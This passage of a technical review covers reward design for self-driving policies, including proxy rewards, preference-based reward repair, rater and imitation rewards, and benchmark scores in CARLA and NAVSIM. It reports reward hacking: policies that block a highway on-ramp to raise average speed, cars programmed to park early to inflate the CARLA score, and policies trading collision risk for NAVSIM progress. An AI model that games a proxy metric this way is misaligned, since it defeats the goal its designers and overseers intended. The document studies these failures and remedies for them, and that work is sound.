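The forecast also introduces error because it commits the car to one path for 2 seconds, whereas in CARLA the policy keeps choosing new paths. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a planner tuned on scores for single paths succeeded in only 78.1% of closed-loop tests, because a small sideways error that hardly affected one path recurred every time the planner made a new one. Training the same starting planner with simulation of the car's movement from one plan to the next raised success to 95.2%.

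Researchers can also improve the traffic forecast. *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how other road users respond to the car's plan, then uses group-relative scoring to choose the car's speed. On ten difficult Bench2Drive routes, switching from recorded to responsive traffic during training raised the driving score from 70.3 to 74.0 and cut collisions from 0.20 to 0.09 per 100 metres. The success rate stayed at 40%, or four of the ten routes.

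However, a learned forecast can introduce a new bias. *AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained only on safe drives often predict a safe outcome for a dangerous path. If the path leads into a pedestrian, for example, the pedestrian may vanish from the predicted scene. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) found the same problem with recordings of real crashes. Given the scene just before impact and the path the car took, existing models rarely predicted the collision. Yan and colleagues added artificial crashes to the training data, and policies tuned with the resulting forecasts gained up to 1.7 points on NAVSIM. Other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car, so this result doesn't show how well such forecasts would work in responsive traffic.

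## Using human judgements and human driving to fix the reward

A simulator can detect a crash, but people may also object to driving that no simulator records as a fault. Several groups have therefore used human judgements, or recordings of human driving, to correct or replace the reward. Much of this work uses the same test case, a simulated highway where automated cars learned to speed up the traffic by not merging into it.

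### The blocked on-ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt simulated a highway that cars join from a ramp in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a single policy set the acceleration of the automated cars on the ramp. The true reward favoured short average commutes and gentle acceleration, but the policy trained on a proxy that replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars.

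Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic didn't have to make room for them. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

An invented example shows how both averages can rise. Suppose there are 40 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp, each has 1 km to drive, and the simulation ends after 300 seconds:

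| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 40 highway cars | 26 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 26 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 26 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Average commute | 38 s | 46 s |

Blocking the ramp raises the average speed whenever the share of cars that stop (here 5%) is smaller than the percentage by which merging slows everyone (here 13%). A stopped car can't lower the average by more than its own share, however long it waits, but its commute time keeps growing.

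Better training might have helped the 2017 CARLA policy, which never learned to drive well. But in the highway merge, a more capable policy scored worse on the true reward. The drop was sudden, so tests of a slightly smaller network would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues tried three other faulty traffic rewards. Penalising lane changes too lightly and measuring speed only near the merge also reduced the true reward, but penalising acceleration too lightly did not.

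### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Average speed is a sensible proxy as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this idea into a definition. They start with a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, which in the highway merge is a model of human driving. A reward *R̃* is a correlated proxy for the true reward *R* if the two have a positive correlation *r* over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy:

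$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma} \cdot \frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

Here *m* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy, and *m̃* and σ̃ are those of the proxy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed meets the definition. But ordinary drivers rarely park on a ramp, so we can infer almost nothing from the correlation about what happens when cars do. In the highway merge and three other realistic tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down once they trained a policy on the proxy.

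Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy:

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\Vert\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \mu_{\text{base}} \left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right)^2$$

*J* is the policy's expected proxy reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The occupancy measure, μ, is the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less.

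Language model developers commonly use a similar penalty, but they compare action probabilities, using the KL divergence. In driving, two policies can choose nearly the same action at every step and still end up in very different situations. For example, a car that brakes slightly harder each time will eventually stop on the ramp. The occupancy measure includes situations as well as actions.

The χ² measure also penalises situations that are rare under the base policy more steeply than KL divergence does. Suppose cars stand still on the ramp for 0.1% of the time under the base policy and 20% under the new one. This adds about 40 to χ² but only about 1 to the KL divergence between the same occupancy measures. If the base policy's share were 1%, the figures would be 3.6 and 0.6. The χ² penalty is therefore heaviest where the base policy provides the least evidence that the proxy works.

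Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising differences in occupancy led to higher true reward than penalising differences in action probabilities in every environment they tested. But the right penalty strength depends on *r*, which a designer can't calculate without knowing the true reward.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the earlier experiments chose *r* by looking at the true reward, which would be impossible in practice. Their method trains the policy against the worst reward that still has a correlation of *r* with the proxy. They derived a formula for this worst reward, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for it.

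If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy (their name for the base policy), the method guarantees that

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; rP - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

where *P* is the new policy's average proxy reward. The guarantee holds if the true reward really has the assumed correlation and the new policy stays within situations and actions that occur under the reference policy.

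The policy can safely depart much further when the correlation is high. With *P* = 1, χ² must be at least 1. The formula guarantees an improvement up to χ² = 5.3 if *r* is 0.9, but only up to 1.1 if *r* is 0.3. With a weak proxy, the policy can safely change little beyond what is needed to raise the proxy reward.

In the traffic task, the proxy reward sums terms for speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward replaces speed with commute time and keeps the same weights. Liu and colleagues trained with *r* = 0.3, which gave the best worst-case return in their search. Their method had a better worst-case return than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but its true return was only comparable.

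They also scored each policy on 1,000 random rewards at each of several correlation levels. In traffic, their main method had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. A second version, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, did best near *r* = 0.3. Its advantage shrank when the worst-case test included features missing from the proxy, such as commute time in this task.

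These results support the claim of robustness, but a method that maximises worst-case return should be expected to score well on it. The calculation also leaves out runs that reach situations the reference policy never visited, because the worst reward there has no lower limit. Liu and colleagues report separately how often these runs occurred. A blocked ramp could be such a situation, so the worst-case score alone could miss the original failure.

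### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A penalty for departing from the reference policy works well only if that policy already drives acceptably. A strong penalty preserves the reference policy's faults, while a weak one lets the new policy exploit the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that when no good reference policy exists, the reward itself has to change. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction to the proxy:

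1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record several runs by this policy and several by the reference policy.
3. Pair every run by one policy with every run by the other, and ask a judge which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far, then return to the first step.

The comparisons therefore concentrate on whatever the trained policy does differently, such as blocking the ramp. To fit the correction, the algorithm assumes that the judge prefers run *A* to run *B* with probability

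$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

where *R* is the corrected return. This alone doesn't determine the correction. If the proxy scores a blocked ramp at 28.6 and a merge at 26, and the judge prefers the merge, the algorithm could either raise the merge's score or lower the blocked ramp's. Two extra terms in the training loss make it favour lowering the blocked ramp's score. One discourages changes to the preferred run in a pair that the proxy ranked wrongly. The other discourages changes to both runs in a pair that the proxy ranked correctly. Both terms weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the algorithm can still raise a reward that was too low.

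Suppose the proxy ranks blocking first and a smooth merge second, while the reference policy merges clumsily. One comparison with the reference lowers the score for blocking, and the smooth merge moves to the top without anyone having judged it. Raising the score for the clumsy merge instead could have taught the policy to copy the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a single comparison can be enough in a small problem like this. They also give a case where the method stops too early. If the new top option is better than the reference but not the best available, the judge approves it and the method stops correcting the reward.

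In the traffic task, they recorded 19 runs by each policy, which gave 19 × 19 = 361 comparisons per round. After two rounds (722 comparisons), the method only matched one that learned the whole reward from comparisons, although it was more stable as training continued. In the other three tasks (pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world), it beat all the alternatives at this stage. With a different faulty traffic reward that left out speed, one round was enough.

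Expert judges would have cost too much, so a program generated all the answers about these runs from the true reward, with random errors. At one minute per comparison, 722 comparisons would take a person 12 hours. But the 361 comparisons in each round involve only 38 different runs, so a person who could score each run reliably would finish much faster.

Real judges might also make more mistakes. In the grid world, the method did worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise in the answers. With twice the noise, a judge who was right 90% of the time on a given pair would be right 75% of the time.

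The method was much less sensitive to the quality of the reference policy than to the original proxy reward. Replacing the reference policy with an untrained network made little difference, because the reference only has to provide a useful contrast. But when the method started from a random reward in the grid world, it did not recover near-optimal behaviour.

### Training on raters' scores

For each scene, a benchmark from the robotaxi company Waymo includes up to three possible driving paths and the scores that human raters gave them. Its rater feedback score gives a planned path credit for being close to a highly rated one. This score is based directly on human opinion, unlike NAVSIM's automatic PDM score.

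Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, trained a planner called DIAL on these ratings. They identified two loopholes in the standard metric and changed the training version to close them:

- The metric checks a path only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the car could swerve in between. The training version checks it at every second from 1 to 5.
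- The metric uses only the rated path that gives the plan its highest score, so a policy can settle for whichever good path is easiest to match. The training version combines all the rated paths, with more weight on those that raters preferred.

At each time point, the training score is

$$\sum_p w_p\, y_p\, d_p, \qquad w_p = \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}$$

where *y* is a path's rating, *d* falls as the plan moves away from that path, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high ratings. Suppose the ratings are 10, 8 and 4, and τ is 0.3. The weights are then 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. A plan that matches only the path rated 8 gets 8 points if the algorithm takes the maximum, but 2.6 under the weighted version. A plan that matches only the best path gets 10 and 5.8. The weighted version therefore makes matching the best path worth more than twice as much, instead of 25% more.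 The policy can't influence the weights, because they depend only on the ratings.

Lu and colleagues trained on 338 rated sequences and tested on another 100, always using the standard metric for the test:

| Training reward | Best score on the 100 test sequences |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 7.696 |
| Standard metric | 7.990 |
| More time points | 7.965 |
| Weighted ratings, τ = 1 | 8.147 |
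| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.130 |
| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.211 |

The improvement over the standard metric comes from the weighted ratings. Adding time points made almost no difference to the score, but this test could hardly have shown a benefit, because the standard metric doesn't measure what happens at 1, 2 and 4 seconds. The best scores are also somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues used the 100 test sequences to choose which version of each policy to report.

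Varying the proposed paths also mattered. For each scene, DIAL generates 16 paths, two for each of eight driving intents such as turning left or slowing down, and compares them using the group-relative scoring that Chen and colleagues also used in CRAFT. When all 16 paths had the same intent, the policies' best test scores were between 7.73 and 7.99, and every policy later got worse.

For one of these policies, the score on the training sequences kept rising while the test score fell. Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking. But the training reward was based on the same ratings that define success, so the policy could equally have failed to generalise from 338 sequences.

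The effort needed to rate paths limits this approach. The set has only 438 rated sequences and at most 1,314 rated paths, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not represent rare or difficult situations well. The ratings cover only a few paths per scene, so a good path that no rater saw can get a low score. Because the benchmark is open-loop, a higher score doesn't show that the car would do better in closed-loop driving.

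### Rewarding closeness to a recorded driver

Recordings of ordinary driving require no raters. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, rewarded a policy for staying close to the position and speed of a recorded human driver in nuPlan:

$$r = 0.7\,\exp\left(-\frac{\delta}{3\kappa}\right) + 0.3\,\exp\left(-\frac{|\Delta v|}{4}\right)$$

Here δ is the distance between the car and the recorded driver's position at the same moment, κ is the distance that the driver covered during the step, and Δ*v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1 point. If the driver covered 1 metre during the step, and the car is 1 metre away and 2 m/s too slow, it earns

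$$0.7 \times 0.72 + 0.3 \times 0.61 = 0.68$$

Dividing by κ allows larger position errors at higher speeds. Without this adjustment and the exponential, the score in reactive traffic fell from 86.5 to 47.6.

The reward has no terms for lane position, comfort or progress, but hand-written rules still end an episode with a 1-point penalty if the car hits something, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded speed. Removing the collision rule lowered the reactive score to 79.1, and removing the off-road rule lowered it to 78.7.

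During training, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If they reacted to the car, the recorded driver's path might no longer be a sensible response to the traffic. Canevaro and colleagues then tested the policy on nuPlan's Val14 scenes with both replayed and reactive traffic, and compared four ways of training the same small network:

| Training method | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
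| Copying the driver's actions | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Learning a reward from the recordings (AIRL) | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Alternating imitation and reinforcement learning (BC-RL) | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Reward for closeness to the recording | 90.4 | 86.5 |

Training with the closeness reward works much better than copying actions because the policy practises recovering from its own errors. It drives in the simulator, drifts away from the recorded driving and learns to come back, which a policy that only copies actions never practises. The previous best imitation planner, Flow Planner, scored 83.3 in reactive traffic with a network about six times as large.

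The closeness reward was also less sensitive to training settings than the Roach reward, which failed almost completely in CARLA when Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batch. Trained with the closeness reward, DriveMLP scored 84.0, 86.5 and 82.5 for mini-batches of 128, 512 and 2,048 steps.

However, the reward treats whatever the recorded driver did as correct. If the driver followed a slow lorry, a car that overtakes safely loses points, and if the driver was speeding, so does a car that keeps to the limit. The reward also fails the parked-car check from Knox and colleagues' audit. When the recorded driver keeps moving, a car that follows the recorded driver closely for several seconds and then crashes earns more reward than one that never sets off.

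In reactive traffic, the policy scored higher than a replay of the recorded human drives, which got 82.0, so it doesn't just copy human driving and its faults. This doesn't show that it drives better than people, because a replay can't respond when other vehicles behave differently than they did in the recording. The policy's failures included turning too wide into the opposite lane, braking late and hitting other vehicles from the side.

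Canevaro and colleagues left planners trained on traffic-rule rewards out of their comparison. On the same reactive test, both versions of CaRL scored above 90. CaRL trained for at least five times as many steps, so the difference in scores may not be due to the reward alone. Using recorded driving saves the designer most of the work of choosing and weighting reward terms, but so far it has not matched a hand-written reward that closely follows the metric.

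## Stopping early to raise the CARLA driving score

Matching the reward to the deployment metric helps only if the metric ranks policies sensibly, and CARLA's driving score did not do so on long routes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) showed that a car could score several times higher by parking after about a kilometre than by driving on. The team used early stopping in that year's CARLA competition, where they came first on the track that allows a detailed map and second on the track that does not.

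### Why stopping paid

Version 2.0 of the leaderboard multiplies route completion by a factor for each infraction, so progress adds points, while an infraction removes a share of the score so far. A car that has driven 6 km of a 10 km route without an infraction has 60 points. Driving the next kilometre can add at most 10 points, but hitting another vehicle removes 40% of the total, or at least 24 points.

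Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a car by its infraction coefficient, *I*, the factor by which an average kilometre multiplies its score. If the car commits *n* infractions of type *j* over *d* kilometres, and each has a penalty factor *p*, then

$$I = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/d}$$

If the car keeps committing infractions at this rate, its score after a fraction *x* of a route of *L* kilometres is

$$\text{score}(x) = 100\,x\,I^{Lx}$$

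The logarithm of the score has the slope 1/*x* + *L* ln *I*. Setting this to zero gives the best place to stop:

$$x^* = -\frac{1}{L \ln I}$$

On a 10 km route, a car with *I* = 0.8, which corresponds to hitting another vehicle every 2.3 km, scores highest if it stops 45% of the way along. It scores 16.5 if it stops there and 10.7 if it finishes the route.

Finishing is the better choice only if *x*\* is at least 1, so *I* must be at least e^(−1/*L*). The official test routes average 10.295 km, so the threshold is 0.907, the figure Zimmerlin and colleagues give. A car whose only infractions are collisions with vehicles must have fewer than two on the whole route to meet this threshold.

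The formula treats infractions as evenly spread, which exaggerates the advantage of stopping early. If the collisions in the example happen at random at the same average rate, the best stopping point becomes 5.7 km. The expected score is 21.0 for a car that stops there and 17.4 for one that finishes the route.

If a car's only infractions are collisions with vehicles, its driving score is highest when it stops after about two collisions, whatever its collision rate. A car that never sets off scores 0. This weakens the argument that the metric is right to reward stopping because a car that crashes every few kilometres should not be driving.

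### Stopping rules in the 2024 competition

Zimmerlin and colleagues entered TransFuser++, a policy that drives using cameras and a laser scanner and was trained to copy the rule-based driver PDM-Lite. They estimated its *I* at 0.43, which gives a best stopping distance of 1.18 km. Because this was only an estimate, they set the limit at 1.5 km. Once the car had covered this distance, according to its speed sensor, their program set the target speed to zero. CARLA ends a route when a car has done nothing for 180 seconds, and it deducts no points for this.

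The winner of the track without a map also stopped early. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, describe a camera-only policy built from a vision-language model. It stopped after a set distance, but only when its wheels were nearly straight, so that it would not park in a junction where other cars might hit it. They submitted it to the official test with several limits:

| Stopping distance | Official driving score |
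|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

Increasing the limit from 1,800 to 2,100 metres raised the score by 2.4 points, more than CarLLaVA's 1.7-point lead over TransFuser++ on that track. Some of that gain may be due to chance. When Renz and colleagues ran the 2,100-metre version three times, it scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3, and the 2,400-metre version had almost the same average. Even so, the choice of where to stop may have affected the ranking as much as the quality of the driving did.

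Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries stopped early in some way, because none completed more than 18.1% of its routes. This inference is uncertain, since a policy can also get stuck. UniAD, an older policy they tested without a stopping rule, completed only 1.4% of the public validation routes.

### Measured scores and a normalised alternative

To measure the effect, Zimmerlin and colleagues ran TransFuser++ with and without a stop after about 1 km on the 20 validation routes in Town13, which average 12.4 km. They tested one version trained on all towns and another trained without Town13:

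| Policy | Route completion | Infraction score | Driving score | Normalised driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns, no early stop | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| All towns, early stop | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 | 2.27 |
| Without Town13, no early stop | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| Without Town13, early stop | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 | 1.30 |
| PDM-Lite, no early stop | 92.4% | 0.44 | 40.20 | 61.55 |

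Stopping early raised the first version's driving score more than fivefold, although the car completed only a sixth as much of each route. The formula predicts an even larger increase, from about 0.05 for the long drive to 3.5 for the short one when *I* = 0.43. The real infractions were probably less evenly spread, so a few routes with hardly any could have raised the average score for the long drives.

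The last column shows the replacement that Zimmerlin and colleagues propose. It multiplies route completion by *I* itself, so the penalty depends on how often the car commits infractions and not on how many it has accumulated:

$$\text{normalised score}(x) = 100\,x\,I$$

For a car with a constant infraction rate, this score rises linearly until the end of the route. Without rescaling, it would also be much higher than the old score for the same driving, so Zimmerlin and colleagues multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2 to keep the numbers in a similar range. This lowers the factor for hitting a vehicle from 0.6 to 0.12.

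Both versions of TransFuser++ had a higher normalised score without the early stop. For the version trained on all towns, stopping early cut route completion by five-sixths but the score by only about half, because *I* was higher on the short drives (0.18 compared with 0.07). A car that stops before its first infraction gets an *I* of 1, no matter how badly it would have driven later, so the normalised score still slightly favours short drives.

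### The penalty in Leaderboard 2.1

CARLA changed its own formula in March 2025 to stop this practice. Version 2.1 divides route completion by 1 plus the sum of the infraction coefficients, such as 0.70 for hitting a vehicle. If the coefficients add up to *k* per kilometre on average, the score after a fraction *x* of the route is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{100\,x}{1 + kLx}$$

The slope of this curve is 100/(1 + *kLx*)², which is always positive. The car in the earlier example hits 0.437 vehicles per kilometre, so *k* is 0.437 × 0.70 = 0.306:

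| Distance driven on a 10 km route | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| 4.5 km | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| 7 km | 14.7 | 22.3 |
| 10 km | 10.7 | 24.6 |

Finishing now gives the highest score, though the last 5.5 km add only 5.7 points. The figures depend on the type of infraction. A car with the same *I* whose only infractions were running red lights would score 28.5 for finishing, because version 2.1 penalizes running red lights less heavily relative to collisions.

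CARLA's developers expected the new formula to make early stopping useless. It does for a car that always stops at a fixed distance, but not for one that tracks its own infractions. Suppose the same car has, by luck, driven 8 km without a collision. If it parks, it scores 80. If it drives on, it has a 58% chance of at least one collision in the last 2 km, and a single collision would reduce its final score to 59. Its expected score for finishing is about 72, so parking gives the higher score.

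This loophole is harder to use than the old one. In version 2.0, the best stopping distance doesn't depend on how many infractions the car has already committed, so the car needs only a distance counter to exploit it. In version 2.1, the car has to detect its own collisions, and it gains from stopping early only on unusually good drives. The normalised score works better in this example because, even with the harsher factors, driving on has an expected score of about 85, compared with 80 for parking.

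### Short routes

The threshold for *I* falls quickly as routes get shorter. The table shows how often a car must hit other vehicles before early stopping pays under version 2.0, according to the formula:

| Test | Typical route length | Threshold for *I* | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 0.15 km | 0.001 | 13 |
| Longest6 v2 | 1.5 km | 0.51 | 1.3 |
| Official test routes | 10.3 km | 0.907 | 0.19 |
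| Town13 validation routes | 12.4 km | 0.92 | 0.16 |

On Bench2Drive, a car would have to collide about twice every 150 metres before stopping early raised its driving score. Stopping would also reduce its success rate to zero. On a 1.5 km route, even a car with TransFuser++'s coefficient of 0.43 would gain less than a point by stopping. This flaw therefore probably did little to raise the driving scores from these two tests in earlier sections.

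*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bench2Drive's short routes, with one hazard each, don't test the long-term planning that a 12 km drive requires. According to *ETA* (2025), Bench2Drive's developers chose short routes because policies' scores on long ones were too similar for a useful comparison.

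### Training on a flawed metric

Suppose a designer follows the advice to match the reward to the metric and sets the reward at each step to the change in the policy's version 2.0 driving score. Without discounting, the total reward equals the driving score. If the policy can't get its infraction rate below the threshold, it gets the highest reward by driving a few kilometres and parking. TransFuser++ and CarLLaVA, which also stop early, learned to drive by imitation, and their developers added the stopping rule by hand.

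The route-completion reward of Jaeger and colleagues avoids encouraging early stops because a collision ends the episode but subtracts only 1 point from those already earned. On a 10 km route, each kilometre of faultless progress is worth 10 points, so driving on earns more than stopping unless the car would crash more than ten times per kilometre on average. Here it helps that the reward values imperfect drives differently from the driving score.

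Before copying a metric into a reward, a designer should therefore check how it ranks drives that contain mistakes, much as Knox and colleagues tested rewards. The 2.0 driving score gives a perfect drive 100 points, so checking only perfect drives would not have revealed the flaw.

### Comparing scores across versions

CARLA advises against comparing results from versions 2.0 and 2.1, even though the routes and scenarios are the same. Without an early stop, TransFuser++ scored about 1 on the Town13 routes under the old formula, while Koran and colleagues measured 4.44 under the new one. Their score rose to 5.07 when they added a module that warns of collisions. Comparing this with the 5.10 that Zimmerlin and colleagues measured under the old formula could hide the improvement, because the older result came from a car that parked after about a kilometre.

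Scores can't be converted between versions 2.0 and 2.1 with a fixed formula, because the two versions can rank two cars differently. A car that finishes its route with five vehicle collisions scores 7.8 under version 2.0 and 22.2 under version 2.1. A car that stops after 15% of the route without a fault scores 15 under both.

CARLA's results files list each infraction on each route, so researchers who kept the files can recalculate an old score with the new formula. But if the car stopped early, the files can't show how it would have driven on the rest of the route.

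Researchers now use at least three versions of the score. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses the 2.1 formula, while *BLUE* (2026) still multiplies the penalties on Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2. *PlanT 2.0* reports the normalised score on the long validation routes and the official driving score on the shorter tests. The official test server, which could have imposed a single standard, had closed temporarily by December 2024, according to *ETA*, and Koran and colleagues still described it as inactive in 2026. Research groups therefore run the public routes themselves, and readers need to know which formula each group used and whether its car stopped early.

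## Training directly on the NAVSIM benchmark score

In CARLA, developers exploited the driving score with a stopping rule. On NAVSIM, many researchers go further and use the benchmark score as the training reward. This makes the reward identical to the metric, but a policy can still exploit whatever the metric doesn't measure. The reward is also dense, because the policy receives it after every decision.

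### How NAVSIM scores a plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the benchmark as a compromise between open-loop tests on real data and closed-loop simulation. Its scenes come from 120 hours of recorded driving. The designers removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading, and scenes in which the human driver scored badly. About 103,000 scenes remain for training and 12,000 for testing.

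In each scene, the policy receives the car's speed and acceleration, sensor data such as camera images, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It then plans a path for the next four seconds. A controller steers a simple model of a car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy gets no new images during the four seconds and can't change its plan.

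The PDM score for the scene is

$$\text{PDM score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| *NC*, no at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; 0.5 for hitting a static object; otherwise 1 |
| *DAC*, drivable-area compliance | 0 for leaving the road area; otherwise 1 |
| *TTC*, time-to-collision | 0 if the car, holding its speed and heading, would at any moment be too close in time to a collision; otherwise 1 |
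| *EP*, progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely cover |
| *C*, comfort | 0 if acceleration or jerk exceeds a set limit; otherwise 1 |

Some collisions don't count, such as when another car hits the policy's car from behind. Researchers average the score over all scenes and usually multiply it by 100. Human drivers score 94.8. Nearly all the points they lose are for progress, because PDM-Closed could often have driven further than they did. A car that holds its speed and heading scores 20.6.

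Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, presented a second version of the benchmark with an extended PDM score. Driving on the wrong side and running a red light now multiply the score down, as collisions do. The weighted average gains a lane-keeping term, *LK*, and replaces the comfort term with two others. *HC* checks the plan together with the car's motion before it, and *EC* checks whether successive plans agree:

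$$NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

Here *DDC* stands for driving direction and *TLC* for traffic lights. The extended score also does not count any fault that the human driver committed in the same scene, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

### The price of a collision

Suppose a plan is perfect except that the car covers only 60% of the distance it safely could. Its PDM score is

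$$\frac{5 + 5 \times 0.6 + 2}{12} = \frac{10}{12} \approx 0.83$$

A faster plan that covers the whole distance scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the car hits another road user, so its expected score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of a collision. A policy that maximises the score would choose this plan whenever *p* is below one in six. The recorded traffic moves the same way every time, but the policy can't see those movements in advance, so it faces this risk across scenes that look alike.

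At 10 m/s, a four-second plan covers 40 metres, so one crash in six plans means about one crash every 240 metres. Under the extended score, the slower plan gets 14/16, or 0.875, so the limit falls to one crash in eight plans.

A collision is penalized so little because NAVSIM scores each scene separately. In CARLA, a crash also reduces the reward the car can get from the rest of its route, but in NAVSIM the car loses at most the score for one scene. The PDM score does pass Knox and colleagues' parked-car check, since a stationary car can get 7/12, or 0.58, while a car that hits another road user gets 0.

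### Tuning a policy on the score

*ReCogDrive* (2025) is a typical example of this kind of training. It combines a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, with a planner that generates paths. Its training has three stages:

1. The vision-language model learns from questions and answers about driving scenes.
2. The planner learns to imitate the paths of human drivers.
3. The policy proposes several paths for each recorded scene, and NAVSIM scores them. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy with group-relative scoring, as in CRAFT and DIAL.

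The last stage keeps the imitation loss, but with a weight of only 0.01.

Each training episode consists of one decision. The policy never encounters the situation its plan leads to, so it gets no practice recovering from its own errors. *ReCogDrive* calls training in a fully closed-loop environment an open challenge.

Tuning raises the score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the released policies before and after the third stage. The 2-billion-parameter version rose from 86.3 to 90.5, and the 8-billion-parameter version from 86.9 to 90.3.

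### More progress and a lower total

Rewarding the score doesn't always produce better results. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-VLA*, tuned a vision-language model that adjusts how much it reasons to the complexity and danger of the scene. They added the parts of their reward one at a time and measured each version with the extended score:

| Training | Progress | No collision | Road area | Time-to-collision | Extended PDM score |
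|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.3 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 88.5 |
| PDM score and a format check | 93.5 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 87.2 |
| Geometry reward added | 88.2 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 89.7 |
| Reasoning reward added | 89.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 90.3 |

With the basic rewards, progress rose by 7 points, but the shortfall on collisions grew from 1.4 to 2.9 points and the total score fell. The geometry reward reversed that fall. It is higher for plans that end close to where the human driver ended up, so the policy gets graded feedback even when several plans pass or fail the same checks. It also discourages the policy from driving much further than the human did.

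This is evidence that a dense geometric term can improve a policy's results on the deployment metric. But the term measures closeness to a human driver's end point, so the result doesn't support penalising distance from the lane centre.

The reward used the original PDM score, but the table shows the extended one, so part of the drop could reflect the difference between the two scores. However, the components they share also got worse, except for progress. Applying the original formula to the average values gives about 0.89 both before and after tuning with the basic rewards. This is a rough estimate, because the benchmark calculates the score scene by scene, but it suggests that the basic rewards hardly raised even the score they targeted.

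Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such results in *FlowR2A*. High-scoring plans tend to lie close to the limits of the pass-or-fail checks, where a small error turns a very good plan into a failure. They trained a policy to generate plans for a requested score, and found that requesting a higher score made its driving worse. To fix this, they trained it with information about how close a collision was and whether the car was on the road at each moment of the plan. They also added a little noise to the progress and total scores so the policy would rely on them less.

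Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, tried to encourage progress only in plans that were already safe. If a plan passes every other check, its reward is

$$R + \lambda\,EP\,(2 - EP)$$

where *R* is the PDM score. All other plans get *R* alone. With λ = 1, the policy scored 88.84 on the full test set, compared with 88.74 after the same amount of extra training on the ordinary score. With λ = 2, it scored 88.72. The gain is small enough to be due to chance, because each figure comes from one training run.

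The formula may explain why the bonus made so little difference. In the earlier example, the slower plan now gets 0.83 + 0.84 = 1.67 points and the faster one gets 2. The policy would still accept a collision risk of up to 16%, almost the same as before.

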